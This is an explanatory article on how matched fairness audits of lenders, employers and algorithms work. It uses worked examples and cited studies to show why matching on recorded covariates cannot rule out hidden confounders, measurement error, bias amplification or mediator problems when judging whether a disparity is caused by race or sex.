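# Matching on observed covariates in fairness audits: what it can show about the cause of a disparity

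## What does a matched fairness audit compare?

A fairness audit examines whether a lender, an employer, a court or a piece of software treats groups of people differently. The groups differ in a sensitive attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or age on which unequal treatment is usually wrong or unlawful. Some audits are required by law. For example, New York City forbids employers to use automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, point out that such laws require an audit but do not specify how a regulator should judge its evidence.

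Matched audits are a common form of evidence about fairness. The auditor checks whether members of two groups who have the same recorded characteristics, such as income or test scores, fared equally well. The statistical method is the same whether a person or an algorithm made the decisions.

### The terms, in one lending example

*Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026) examines 89,465 applications for home-purchase loans in New York State in 2022. Lenders turned down 17.0% of the Black applicants and 9.5% of the White ones. This difference of 7.5 percentage points is a disparity, meaning any difference in outcomes between groups, whatever its cause.

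The gap in denial rates doesn't, on its own, show much about its cause. White applicants had an average income of about $204,500 and Black applicants about $143,600. Black applicants also carried more debt relative to income (39.1% against 36.2%) and asked to borrow a larger share of the property's value (86.7% against 79.0%). A lender who avoided risky loans without knowing anyone's race would probably also have turned down Black applicants more often. Income, debt and loan size are covariates, which are recorded features of a person or case other than the sensitive attribute and the outcome.

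What an auditor would like to know is what the lender would have done with the same application from a person of another race. In this way of thinking each applicant has two potential outcomes: the decision they would get as a Black applicant, written Y(1), and the decision they would get as a White applicant, written Y(0). The effect of race on that applicant's decision is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody ever sees both, so the auditor has to estimate the missing one from somebody else's application. (Whether it makes sense to imagine the same person with a different race is a dispute of its own.)

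Comparing one person's application with another's can mislead because of confounders. A confounder is a factor that affects the outcome and differs between the groups for reasons other than the effect the auditor wants to measure. For example, cash savings could be a confounder. If loan officers look at savings, and White applicants have more of them, then a Black and a White applicant with equal incomes may get different decisions from an officer who ignores race. If the data set doesn't record savings, they are an unobserved confounder.

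A mediator is a factor through which the sensitive attribute affects the outcome. If an employer paid a Black worker less because of race, and a lender then turned the worker down for low income, income is a mediator. An auditor who compares only people with equal incomes removes that part of the effect of race. This may be the right way to test whether loan officers treat equal applications equally, but it is the wrong way to measure the total effect of race on a borrower's outcome. Rajamanickam treats income, debt, loan size and credit score as mediators, and estimates that about 77% of the racial gap runs through them. That estimate needs some caution, partly because the credit scores are guesses. For rejected applicants, Rajamanickam inferred them from the reasons lenders gave for the rejection, so the covariate partly reflects the outcome.

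### The steps of a matched audit

The auditor begins by choosing the covariates, and can't make this choice statistically. Jafta and colleagues want the auditor's client or regulator to declare who counts as comparable to whom before anyone looks at the outcomes, and to give a reason for each feature that experts and affected people can challenge. Their example is location. An insurer may fairly charge more for flood cover where it rains heavily, but a lender who marks people down for living in a poor neighbourhood is using geography as a stand-in for disadvantage. Location may predict the outcome well in both cases, so the auditor can't use predictive power to decide whether to match on it.

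A matched audit can match people on very few features. In the Apple Card dispute of 2019, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak reported a credit limit ten times his wife's although their finances were similar. Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, built a fairness measure with that case in mind. They pick a small set of features that they regard as fair grounds for a decision (assets and credit score, for a credit card) and compare people across groups who are alike on those features. In their experiments they use one such feature per data set. Two people matched on one feature can still differ in nearly everything else a lender considers.

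With one covariate, an auditor can sort people into bins. For example, *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, divides the data by job sector and finds that a salary gap between women and men persists in 15 of 20 sectors. Binning quickly stops working as covariates are added. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 bins, and many of them will hold members of only one group, or nobody.

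The usual remedy is the propensity score, which the statisticians Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin introduced in 1983. It is the estimated probability of belonging to a group, given the covariates:

e(x) = Pr(A = 1 | X = x)

Here A is 1 for members of the group of interest and 0 for everyone else, and X is the list of covariates. The auditor typically fits a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no variables, that predicts race from income, debt and the other covariates, without using the loan decisions. If an applicant's score is 0.3, then about three in ten applicants with similar covariates are Black. Rosenbaum and Rubin proved that, among people with the same true score, the covariates have the same distribution in both groups, so matching on the score can replace matching on the whole list.

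That holds for groups, but two people with the same score may still be very different. One may have a low income and a small loan, and the other a high income and a large loan. This is why *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities* (2026), which uses the score to find comparable urban areas, also gives a separate figure for each covariate alongside the score.

The auditor then pairs applicants, in the simplest version by matching each Black applicant to the White applicant with the nearest score. Details can affect the result, such as whether one White applicant may be in several pairs and how far apart two paired scores may be. Some applicants will have no counterpart. Overlap is the condition that every kind of case in one group also occurs in the other. Where it fails, the auditor usually drops the people concerned, so the finding doesn't cover them.

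The auditor then checks balance, meaning how similar the matched groups are on the recorded covariates. A common measure is the standardised difference, which is the gap between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation. If balance is poor, the auditor changes the matching and tries again. A strength of the method is that the auditor can do all of this before anyone looks at the outcomes, and so can't steer the matching towards a preferred answer.

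Only now does the auditor compare outcomes. Whatever difference remains between the matched groups is the residual gap. So far it is a description: people who are alike on these covariates fared differently. To call it the effect of race, the auditor needs ignorability, the assumption that, among people with the same covariates, group membership is unrelated to the outcomes each person would get under either value of the attribute. In symbols:

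(Y(0), Y(1)) ⊥ A | X

where ⊥ means "is independent of". In a randomised trial a coin flip makes this true. Nobody flips a coin for race or sex, so the auditor has to argue that the covariates capture every relevant difference, and the data cannot confirm it. Good balance doesn't help, since it concerns recorded covariates only.

The causal reading also requires that one person's outcome doesn't depend on another person's group. This is reasonable for mortgages, but less so for a job with one vacancy, where an offer to one applicant means another doesn't get the job.

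### Two definitions of fairness, and two answers

Khademi, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, gave an early and unusually explicit version of such an audit. They turn the question of whether a decision discriminates into the question of whether the sensitive attribute has a causal effect on it, and they offer two definitions of a fair decision rule:

- Fair on average causal effect (FACE): E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = 0, where E is the average over the whole population.
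- Fair on average causal effect on the treated (FACT): E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A = 1] = 0, where the average covers members of the protected group only.

"The treated" is a term from medical statistics. Here, being a woman, for example, corresponds to taking the drug in a trial. In hiring, FACE compares the hiring rate if every applicant were a woman with the rate if every applicant were a man. FACT considers only the women who applied, and compares their hiring rate with the rate the same women would have had as men.

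To estimate FACE, Khademi and colleagues weight each person by their group's overall share of the data divided by their probability of belonging to that group given their covariates. Suppose women make up half the data, and one woman's working hours and other features are so typical of men that her probability of being a woman is 0.02. Her weight is 0.5 / 0.02 = 25, so she counts as 25 women. The weighting should make the two groups' covariates similar. Khademi and colleagues then regress the outcome on the attribute and the covariates in the weighted data to get the estimate.

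To estimate FACT, they matched people and then ran a similar regression on those who were matched. They tried five ways of matching. The strictest, which pairs only people with identical covariates, found no pairs, leaving four methods that rely on the propensity score.

Khademi and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data in which the outcome depends on five features and not on the group. Both estimates were correctly close to zero. The data had no unrecorded factors, so the test shows that the method works when ignorability holds.

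Their first real data set, known as Adult, comes from the US census of the 1990s and records whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. Women and men in it differ greatly on the 45 covariates. Before matching, their average propensity scores (on a logarithmic scale) were 3.35 standard deviations apart. "Full matching", which sorts people into small sets that each contain at least one woman and one man, reduced the distance to 0.0009. Women's odds of high pay were still only about 0.56 times men's. The other three methods gave odds ratios between 0.52 and 0.56. Odds are the chance of an event divided by the chance of its absence, so if the men in a set have a 30% chance of high pay, an odds ratio of 0.56 gives the women matched with them about a 19% chance.

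The distance of 0.0009 is slightly weaker evidence of a good match than it looks, because it is measured on the same score that Khademi and colleagues matched on. They also inspected plots for the separate covariates. Full matching achieved this close match for only 28,650 of the 46,033 people, because the rest fell outside the range of scores in which both women and men occur.

Khademi and colleagues note that their estimates, including the 0.56, probably capture only the direct effect of being a woman on pay. The covariates are unlikely to cause a person's sex, but sex may well affect some of them, such as working hours. Those covariates are mediators, and the estimate leaves out any effect that works through them. It also can't show that any particular employer discriminated, because no single decision-maker set the pay recorded in a census.

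The other real data set covers stops by the New York police in 2014, with arrest as the outcome. Khademi and colleagues compared White men with men the police had recorded as "Black-Hispanic". This label probably refers to men who are both Black and Hispanic, rather than to all Black and all Hispanic men, since the two groups being compared supplied only 7,593 complete records out of 45,787 stops. When they weighted the whole population, they found that Black-Hispanic men had 1.31 times the odds of arrest that White men had, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). When they used matching, they found no significant difference with any of the four methods.

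Weighting and matching can give different results and both be correct, because they average over different people. In an invented case of 1,000 stops, half are at night and half by day. Of the 500 men stopped at night, 400 are Black-Hispanic, compared with 100 of the 500 stopped by day. Suppose being Black-Hispanic has no effect on the chance of arrest at night but raises it by 10 percentage points by day. FACE, the average effect over all 1,000 stops, is then 5 points. FACT, the average effect over the 500 Black-Hispanic men, is only (400 × 0 + 100 × 10) / 500 = 2 points, because most of them were stopped at night.

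Khademi and colleagues suggest that something like this happened in the police data, but the matching and weighted estimates may differ only by chance. The four matching estimates are odds ratios from 1.05 to 1.38, a range that includes the weighted estimate of 1.31. Full matching gave 1.17, and its standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.84 to 1.63, which mostly overlaps the weighted estimate's interval of roughly 1.03 to 1.68. The weighted estimate is just statistically significant and the full matching estimate is not, but this is weak evidence that the two conflict, and even weaker evidence that the police did not discriminate.

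In the Adult data, the weighted estimate was 0.34, further from equality than the matched estimate of 0.56. Different populations may explain part of this gap, and so may the weights. When few women resemble men on the observed covariates, a handful of unusual people can get very large weights and make the estimate unstable. The weighted estimate's standard error was about three times that of the matched estimate. Because weighting and matching both assume ignorability, Khademi and colleagues also ran a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong an unobserved confounder would have to be to change a conclusion.

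### Matched audits since then

Later auditors have applied matching to errors and accuracy as well as to decisions. In *Under the Radar*, Kondmann and Zhu (2021) audited models that estimate poverty in Indian villages from satellite images of lights at night. They matched each village that had an above-median share of scheduled tribes, the official term for India's indigenous communities, to a village outside that group with similar location, population, electrification and poverty. The models' poverty estimates were about one percentage point higher for the tribal villages than for their matches. Because the villages were matched on measured poverty, the difference in predictions is approximately the difference in errors.

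Ladhania, Ho and colleagues followed the textbook procedure more closely in *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* (October 2026), an audit of a model that predicts which surgical patients in Michigan will keep taking opioids. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who keeps taking opioids than to one who doesn't. The AUC was 0.93 for Black patients and 0.86 for White patients, which surprised the researchers because Black patients were under 5% of the sample. They estimated propensity scores from gender and the predictors in two opioid models, matched each Black patient to one or two White patients, and checked covariate balance. Among the matched White patients, the AUC rose to 0.88 or 0.89.

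Ladhania and colleagues attribute the difference to the Black patients being a more mixed group, with more people at very high and very low risk, which makes them easier to rank. The difference was no longer statistically significant after matching, partly because so few White patients remained. With one match per Black patient, the interval around the White patients' AUC widened from 0.85–0.88 to 0.83–0.94. A gap of about four points remained, and Ladhania and colleagues say they can't rule out unmeasured confounding.

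In *Whence Is A Model Fair?*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead use matching to choose the cases on which to test a model. They worry that a random test set inherits the imbalances of the training data, so that a fairness metric reflects the sample as much as the model. They split the test set into people who have a close counterpart in the other group and people who don't, and compute the metrics again. When they compared women and men in the Adult data, the matched part held 19% of the test cases. The gap between women's and men's rates of favourable predictions was 19 percentage points in the full test set and zero in the matched part. The gap between groups fell to zero in all eight comparisons they ran, across six data sets.

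A result that uniform deserves suspicion. Peng and colleagues describe the propensity score in the usual way, but the algorithm they print fits the score model to the outcome labels (high pay or not) instead of group membership. People matched on this score have similar predicted outcomes, so the matched groups will have nearly equal rates of favourable predictions whatever the model does to everyone else. Peng and colleagues then treat the matched people as free of discrimination and the unmatched as more likely to be its victims, and adjust the decision thresholds for the unmatched. But the lack of a match mainly indicates that the other group has no comparable person, so the comparison can't show whether the model treats the unmatched person well or badly.

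Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, applied FACE, FACT and a machine-learning method called a causal forest to data on COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. They found risk scores 12% to 19% higher for Black people than for otherwise similar people, and they conclude that race "actually causes higher risk scores". They take the agreement of the three methods as support for that conclusion. The agreement shows that the finding doesn't depend on the choice between weighting, matching and forests. But all three methods adjust for recorded covariates and need ignorability, so none of the estimates would account for a factor missing from the data.

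## Why does matching leave unrecorded differences in place?

Matching balances the recorded covariates and also makes the two groups more alike on anything correlated with them. For example, if people with higher incomes tend to repay debts more reliably, matching on income removes part of any difference in repayment between the groups. The rest of the difference remains, and it can make the residual gap larger or smaller than the effect of the sensitive attribute, or even give it the opposite sign.

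### The two parts of a residual gap

A stratum is a set of people with the same recorded covariates, X = x. Within a stratum the auditor compares the average outcome in the group of interest (A = 1) with the average among everyone else (A = 0):

observed gap = E[Y | A = 1, X = x] − E[Y | A = 0, X = x]

The first average is of Y(1) and the second is of Y(0), since everyone's actual outcome is the potential outcome for their own group. The derivation needs one more quantity, E[Y(0) | A = 1, X = x]. This is the average outcome that members of the group of interest would have had as members of the other group, and nobody observes it. Subtracting it and adding it back leaves the gap unchanged but splits it in two:

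observed gap = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A = 1, X = x] + {E[Y(0) | A = 1, X = x] − E[Y(0) | A = 0, X = x]}

The first part is the causal effect of the attribute on members of the group of interest. The part in braces is the difference the two groups would have shown anyway. *Matching Methods*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, calls this difference selection bias. Ignorability implies it is zero. Matching can't make it zero, because matching only holds X fixed, and X is already fixed in both terms.

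A linear model shows what the bias depends on. Suppose that

Y = α + τA + βX + γU + ε

where τ is the effect of the attribute, U is a hidden factor, γ is the effect of U on the outcome, and ε is noise unrelated to the rest. Two people in the same stratum have the same X, so α and βX cancel:

observed gap = τ + γ × {E[U | A = 1, X = x] − E[U | A = 0, X = x]}

The error from a hidden factor, called omitted-variable bias, equals the factor's effect on the decision multiplied by the difference in the factor between the matched groups. The error is zero if the factor has no effect on the decision or is equally common in both groups.

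### Two lenders and a hidden payment history

Consider an invented lender that approves 90% of applicants with a good payment history and 40% of those with a bad one, whatever group they belong to. An auditor has matched majority and minority applicants on income and every other recorded covariate, but the data don't include payment history. Among the matched applicants, 70% of the majority and 50% of the minority have good histories. The approval rates are:

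- Majority: 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40% = 75%
- Minority: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%

The auditor finds a gap of 10 percentage points at a lender that ignores group membership. The linear formula gives the same answer. A good history raises the chance of approval by 50 points, and it is 20 points less common in the minority, so the bias is 0.5 × (−20) = −10 points.

A second lender does discriminate. It approves majority applicants at the same rates of 90% and 40%, but its rates for minority applicants are 10 percentage points lower, at 80% and 30%. This time more of the minority applicants have good histories, 70% compared with 50% of the majority.

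- Majority: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%
- Minority: 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65%

The discrimination is real and the auditor finds no gap, because an effect of −10 points and a bias of +10 points cancel.

### Why the data cannot settle the matter

The auditor of the first lender knows only the approval rates of 75% and 65%, which many different lenders would produce. In each row of this table, 70% of majority applicants have good histories, and the lender approves majority applicants at the original rates. The rows differ only in minority applicants' histories and in how the lender treats those applicants.

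| Minority applicants with good histories | Effect of belonging to the minority | Minority approval rates (good history, bad history) | Overall minority approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 90%, 40% | 65% |
| 60% | −5 points | 85%, 35% | 65% |
| 70% | −10 points | 80%, 30% | 65% |
| 80% | −15 points | 75%, 25% | 65% |

In the first row there is no discrimination. In the third, the two groups have identical histories and discrimination accounts for the whole gap. In the last, the effect of discrimination is larger than the gap. The possible effects run from 10 points in the minority's favour (if only 30% of them have good histories) to 25 points against them (if all do). Statisticians say that the effect is not identified, which means that different values of it imply the same distribution of recorded data.

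A balance table can't reveal unrecorded differences, because it shows only the recorded covariates, which match in every row. *Matching Methods* includes a table that may mislead here, since it lists unobserved factors as balanced "on average" under exact matching. That is true in an experiment that sorts people into matched sets and then randomises within each set, but there is no reason to expect it without randomisation. The chapter also warns that no matching algorithm can fix an analysis in which ignorability fails.

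A larger sample doesn't help either. The 95% interval around the 10-point gap is about ±4 points with 1,000 matched applicants in each group and about ±0.4 points with 100,000. The auditor can measure the gap more precisely but still can't tell how much of it is effect and how much is bias from unrecorded differences.

A more accurate machine learning model has the same limit. It better estimates the chance of approval for each combination of group and covariates, but those chances are the same for all the lenders in the table. Machine learning can help if it lets the auditor use richer data that contain traces of the hidden factor, such as bank transactions that show missed payments. The improvement then comes from the new data, and the auditor has to argue that they capture enough of the hidden factor.

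### Covariates that contain errors

A recorded factor can still be partly hidden because the recorded value only approximates it, as with test scores. A person's true score is the average they would get if they took the test many times, and any single score also includes luck. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences in true scores.

Suppose that majority applicants for a job average 60 on a test, minority applicants average 50, and the reliability within each group is 0.8. The auditor matches a majority and a minority applicant who both scored 55. Brennan (2012), in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*, gives the standard formula for the true score to expect from an observed one, if the relationship is linear:

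expected true score = (1 − reliability) × group mean + reliability × observed score

- Majority: 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 55 = 56
- Minority: 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 55 = 54

A majority applicant who scores 55 is below the group's average, and so is more likely to have scored below their true level than above it, while the reverse holds for a minority applicant with the same score, who is above their group's average. The matched applicants therefore differ by 2 points on average in what the test is supposed to measure, even though the balance table shows no difference. In general, the remaining difference is (1 − reliability) × the difference between the group means. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, finds the same term in a model of admissions. In that model, candidates from two groups who only just meet the admission threshold can differ in true quality because their groups have different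 averages, so a gap in quality isn't enough to show that the threshold was biased.

The 56 and 54 are group averages, and they would be a poor basis for correcting any individual's score. As Brennan points out, a person has a different expected true score for each group they belong to. The same applicant would get one estimate from the average for women and another from the average for people under 30.

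The 2 points matter if true ability affects the audited outcome other than through the recorded score. If an employer hires on that score and knows nothing else about ability, true ability has no other way to affect the decision, and matching on the score is correct. But an interviewer may well learn something about true ability that the score missed, and true ability directly affects outcomes such as later job performance.

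The economist Arthur Goldberger described another case in which measurement errors are harmless. Critics of programmes for disadvantaged children had argued that the usual statistical adjustments would make a useless programme look harmful, because the children in it were less able to begin with. In *Selection Bias in Evaluating Treatment Effects* (1972), Goldberger modelled a programme with no effect and a pretest that measures ability imperfectly. If the programme takes children whose true ability is below average, adjusting for the pretest does make it look harmful, by up to 1.6 standard deviations of true ability as the test approaches pure noise. If it takes children whose pretest score is below average, the adjusted estimate is correctly zero, because membership of the programme carries no information about ability beyond what is already in the score. Fairness auditors can't rely on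 this exception, because race and sex aren't assigned on the basis of a test score.

Matching on a propensity score doesn't remove the problem. *Propensity score analysis with latent covariates* (2019) explains that errors in a covariate also distort the estimated score, and that the true covariate stays unbalanced after matching or weighting. There are partial remedies when the size of the error is known. In *Propensity score adjustment when errors in achievement measures inform treatment assignment*, Wasserman, Hansen and Elliott (2025) studied a programme in Texas that adds days to the school year. They wanted to compare schools with similar results for particular groups of pupils, but some schools had so few pupils in a group that its average test score was very noisy. They used the error margins that states publish for their tests to predict each group's true average, and built propensity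 scores meant to balance the true averages. Their preferred version balanced the predicted true scores better than an ordinary propensity score did, even though the ordinary score used more complete data. This method corrects for noise in a measured factor, but not for differences in factors that nobody measured.

### Lord's paradox

In 1967 the psychometrician Frederic Lord published a two-page puzzle about comparing groups that differ from the start. A university weighs its students in September and again in June to find out whether its dining hall food affects male and female students differently. Two statisticians analyse the same weights. The first sees that neither group's average has changed and concludes that there is no sign of any effect. The second compares male and female students who weighed the same in September, finds that the male students were heavier in June, and concludes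 that they gained more.

Invented weights show how both can be right about the figures. Suppose the men average 70 kg and the women 60 kg in both months, and people tend to move a fifth of the way back towards their own group's average over the year. A man who weighs 65 kg in September will weigh 66 kg in June on average, and a woman who weighs 65 kg will weigh 64 kg. Men therefore end up 2 kg heavier on average than women who had the same September weight, though neither group's average has changed. The arithmetic is the same as for the test scores. A pay audit has the same structure if it matches women and men on starting salary and compares their current salaries.

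A different adjustment method wouldn't have helped the second statistician. *Why Matching, Analysis of Covariance, and Multiple Regression Analysis Generally Fail* (O'Connor, 1973) showed that the three methods give the same estimate when both groups have normally distributed scores and the same slope between the first measurement and the second. That estimate is the actual effect plus an artefact of the groups regressing towards different averages. O'Connor adds that measurement error isn't the root of the problem. Perfectly accurate scales would produce the same puzzle if people's weights really drifted towards their group's average.

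Lord concluded that there is "no logical or statistical procedure that can be counted on" to allow for uncontrolled differences that existed beforehand. Pearl (2016) reprints the passage in *Lord's Paradox Revisited*.

Paul Holland and Donald Rubin replied in the 1980s that both of Lord's statisticians are right if they only describe the data. A causal conclusion about the diet needs an assumption about what the students would have weighed on a different diet, and there are no data on that. If each student's weight would have stayed the same on the other diet, the first statistician's answer follows. If it would have changed as the second statistician's regression line predicts from September weight, the second's approach is justified. O'Connor (1973), in *Unraveling Lord's Paradox*, had already argued that any such adjustment depends on assumptions about circumstances that didn't occur,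 and that different assumptions can give conflicting estimates.

Pearl, a computer scientist known for work on causal diagrams, thinks Lord gave up too early. Pearl treats sex as the cause and September weight as a mediator. The first statistician then estimates the total effect of sex on weight gain, and the second estimates the direct effect, which excludes any effect through September weight. In the invented example, the direct effect is 2 kg. Men also start 10 kg heavier, and people lose on average a fifth of any extra starting weight, which reduces men's gain by 2 kg. The total effect is 2 − 2 = 0. Both statisticians are right, and the university has to decide which effect it wants to know about.

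This resolves the apparent contradiction, but Pearl's calculation of the direct effect assumes that no unrecorded factor affects both September and June weight. An auditor who matches on a mediator must make the same assumption. So Lord was too pessimistic about differences that have been recorded accurately, but roughly right about the rest.

Tennant, Tomova and colleagues (2023), in *Lord's 'paradox' explained*, measured these errors by simulating students for whom they knew the true effect. Being male added 6.0 kg to June weight at any given September weight. Comparing average weight gains gave an effect of 0.0 kg. Comparing students with equal September weights gave 6.0 kg when the scales were accurate and 7.8 kg when September weight contained random error. Averaging two September weighings reduced that estimate to 7.0 kg.

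Tennant and colleagues then added physical activity, which differed by sex and affected weight in both months. When they ignored it, the estimate fell to 2.4 kg with accurate weights and was 5.3 kg with the inaccurate scales. The second figure is close to the right answer only because two errors partly cancelled. When they accounted properly for physical activity but kept the inaccurate scales, the estimate rose to 9.1 kg, which is further from the truth than the estimate with both errors.

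### When another covariate increases the bias

Auditors often respond to concerns about hidden factors by matching on more covariates. This usually helps if the new covariate is a confounder with a strong effect on the outcome. But matching on some covariates enlarges the bias that hidden factors cause, an effect statisticians call bias amplification.

An auditor might want to know whether an insurer treats people with a disability certificate worse than people without one. Two regions each have 100 residents, half of them severely ill and half mildly ill, but the auditor can't see how ill anyone is. In the generous region, doctors certify everyone who is severely ill and half of those who are mildly ill. In the strict region, they certify half of the severely ill and nobody else. The region has no effect on the insurer's decisions.

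Across both regions, 75 of the 100 people with certificates are severely ill, compared with 25 of the 100 without, a hidden difference of 50 percentage points. When the auditor matches on region, the hidden difference rises to 67 points in both regions. In the generous region, two-thirds of certificate holders are severely ill and none of the others are. In the strict region, all certificate holders are severely ill and so are a third of the others. Before matching, some people had a certificate merely because of where they lived, which weakened the link between certificates and illness. Matching on region removed that harmless variation, so a larger share of the remaining variation in certificates was tied to unrecorded illness.

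Pearl (2012), in *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates*, derives the size of the increase for linear models. If a covariate affects who is in the group, but is unrelated to the hidden factor and affects the outcome only through group membership, then adjusting for it multiplies the bias by

1 / (1 − c²)

where c is the correlation between the covariate and group membership. In the certificate example c is 0.5, so the factor is 1.33, which turns 50 points into 67. A correlation of 0.8 would multiply the bias by 2.8.

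A covariate that also affects the outcome directly does two things at once. Adjusting for it removes the bias that it causes itself and amplifies the bias from whatever is still hidden. Pearl shows that, when all the effects are positive, the adjustment reduces the total bias only if

(effect on the outcome) / (effect on group membership) ≥ (bias from the hidden factor) / (1 − c²)

The better a covariate predicts group membership, the harder this condition is to meet. Pearl therefore advises choosing covariates for their importance to the outcome. An auditor who builds a propensity score by looking for good predictors of group membership is using the wrong criterion.

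The condition has limited practical use because it depends on the bias from the hidden factor, which the auditor doesn't know. The recorded data may not even show whether a covariate affects only group membership or also affects the outcome, since both kinds can produce exactly the same data in Pearl's linear model. *Instrumental variables as bias amplifiers with general outcome and confounding* (2017) extends this result to a wide class of models and suggests running the analysis with and without the doubtful covariate. If the two estimates are close, amplification isn't a concern, although both may still contain the original bias. If they differ, the auditor needs outside knowledge to choose between them.

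It is unclear how often amplification seriously worsens the bias. Pearl found non-linear models in which adjusting for such a covariate reduces the bias. *Causal Simulation Experiments* (2020) describes a case in which ten recorded variables explain 90% of the variation in the hidden factor, and warns that adjusting for them may still increase the bias. But *Simulation Experiments as a Causal Problem* (2023) notes that the only large simulation study of the problem found little amplification except from covariates that affect only group membership.

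There is also reason to expect less amplification in audits of race and sex, because amplification in Pearl's model requires a covariate that helps determine who is in the group, and few covariates in a loan file determine anyone's race. If race comes first and separately affects both the covariate and the hidden factor, matching on the covariate leaves the hidden difference unchanged. Amplification is more plausible for attributes that somebody assigns, such as disability status, or race as recorded by a police officer.

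### Imperfect proxies

Auditors rarely have the factor they really want to match on, so they use a proxy. For example, they may match on income because they can't observe a family's overall financial security. Dalal, Horng and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding*, worked out the bias that remains after this kind of adjustment. In their linear model the proxy equals the hidden factor plus random error, and the remaining bias is

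γ × Var(error) × b / V

Here γ is again the hidden factor's effect on the outcome, and Var(error) is the variance of the error in the proxy. The last two terms, b and V, come from a regression that uses the proxy to predict the exposure, which in a fairness audit is group membership. The coefficient of the proxy is b, and V is the variance in exposure that the proxy leaves unexplained. An auditor can calculate both from the recorded data.

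When the two groups' scores have the same spread, this formula simplifies to the calculation in the test-score example. The matched groups differ by (1 − 0.8) × 10 = 2 points on the hidden factor, and the bias is γ times that difference. If the group averages were 70 and 50 instead of 60 and 50, the matched groups would differ by 4 points. So the more the groups differ on a proxy, the more bias remains after matching on it.

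Dalal and colleagues illustrate the danger with two simulated studies that look almost the same. In both, the proxy has a reliability of 0.8. The estimated effects are 3.48 and 3.32, the standard errors are nearly equal, and so are the values of a common measure of how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the estimate away (0.83 and 0.84). But the true effects are 2.4 and 3.0, so the first estimate is too high by about 1.1 and the second by only about 0.3. The main warning sign is how much of the variation in exposure the proxy explains, which the simulation sets at about 80% in the first study and about 22% in the second.

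Dalal and colleagues use smoking in the United States as their real example. Age, race, schooling and a poverty index predicted smoking somewhat better in 2015–16 than in 1971–74. The AUC rose from 0.61 to about 0.70 for men and from 0.65 to about 0.70 for women. Dalal and colleagues conclude that estimates of the harm from smoking are more vulnerable to hidden social differences in recent data than in older data. Their main evidence is the enormous growth in the ratio b / V for the poverty index, but much of that growth may be an artefact. The coefficient for men is 640 times as large in the later survey, which suggests that the two surveys recorded the index in different units. If the earlier survey used hundredths, the ratios would still differ clearly between the two periods, but by far less.

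The formula also assumes that the error in the proxy is unrelated to the exposure. Dalal and colleagues show that without this assumption the bias can go in either direction. Income is likely to violate the assumption in a fairness audit. If employers underpay minority workers, a minority applicant will tend to have better skills and steadier work than a majority applicant with the same income. A lender that considered those qualities and ignored race would approve the minority applicant more often. Equal approval rates at equal incomes would then conceal discrimination, as they did at the second lender.

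## Can race or sex be treated as a cause?

Statisticians developed matching for treatments such as drugs. A doctor could have prescribed the drug or not, so a patient's two potential outcomes are easy to define. The drug can't have affected the patient's age, weight or medical history at the time of the prescription, so an analyst can match on them without removing part of the drug's effect.

People have a race and a sex from birth, and nearly everything in a job application comes later. *Potential Outcomes And Causal Effects of Immutable Characteristics* (Greiner, 2007) describes two objections that researchers have raised to causal claims about such traits. The first is that nobody can change them. The second is that almost every measurable variable comes after them and may be one of their effects.

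An invented employer shows why the order matters. It receives 1,000 applications from White people and 1,000 from Black people.

| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a degree | 60% | 40% |
| Offer rate with a degree | 50% | 40% |
| Offer rate without a degree | 20% | 10% |
| Overall offer rate | 38% | 22% |

The overall gap is 16 percentage points, and matching on degrees reduces it to 10. An auditor who regards degrees as a confounder will treat the 6 points that matching removed as confounding bias. But if unequal schools kept some Black applicants from getting a degree, then degrees are a mediator, and those 6 points are at least partly an effect of race.

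Parents' wealth is harder to classify. An applicant's race didn't cause the wealth their parents had before the applicant was born, but the history of slavery and segregation shaped both the racial categories and the gap in wealth. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* suggests that the classification may depend on timing, since socioeconomic position at birth may confound the effect of race, while position in adulthood may mediate it. It also quotes a stricter view from Kaufman and Cooper, who place all of a person's measured social, physiological and psychological status "downstream" of race.

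Family background hardly confounds a comparison of women and men, unlike a comparison by race, because rich and poor families have boys and girls in nearly the same proportions. But schooling, work history and working hours come after sex and may be mediators.

### "No causation without manipulation"

Paul Holland, one of the two statisticians who replied to Lord, drew the strictest conclusion, that only something that could in principle be a treatment in an experiment can be a cause. His 1986 slogan for this was "no causation without manipulation". *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) traces the idea to an influential text on experimental design.

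The argument starts from the definition of an effect as Y(1) − Y(0) for one person. If a teacher coaches a student before an exam, both outcomes are defined, because the teacher could have chosen not to coach the same student. But a student with a different sex or race would differ in so many ways that Holland no longer considers them the same student. On this view, a Black applicant's outcome as a White person is undefined. This problem is more basic than an unobserved confounder, because an auditor couldn't estimate the effect even with a complete set of covariates. The 10-point gap at the invented employer would be only an association.

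Holland (2003), in *Causation and Race*, argues that the main role of race in a causal study is to show how the effects of other causes differ between groups. For example, if the employer stopped asking for degrees, an auditor could compare how much this raised the offer rates of Black and White applicants, without having to imagine any applicant as a different race.

Pearl defines intervention more broadly, to include processes that nobody could carry out. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* notes one of his examples, the moon's gravity, which causes the tides although nobody can move the moon. This is a good reply to the claim that a cause must be something people can change. It helps less with race, because we can use physics to work out what would happen if the moon were closer, but it is unclear which facts about an applicant would have to change along with their race.

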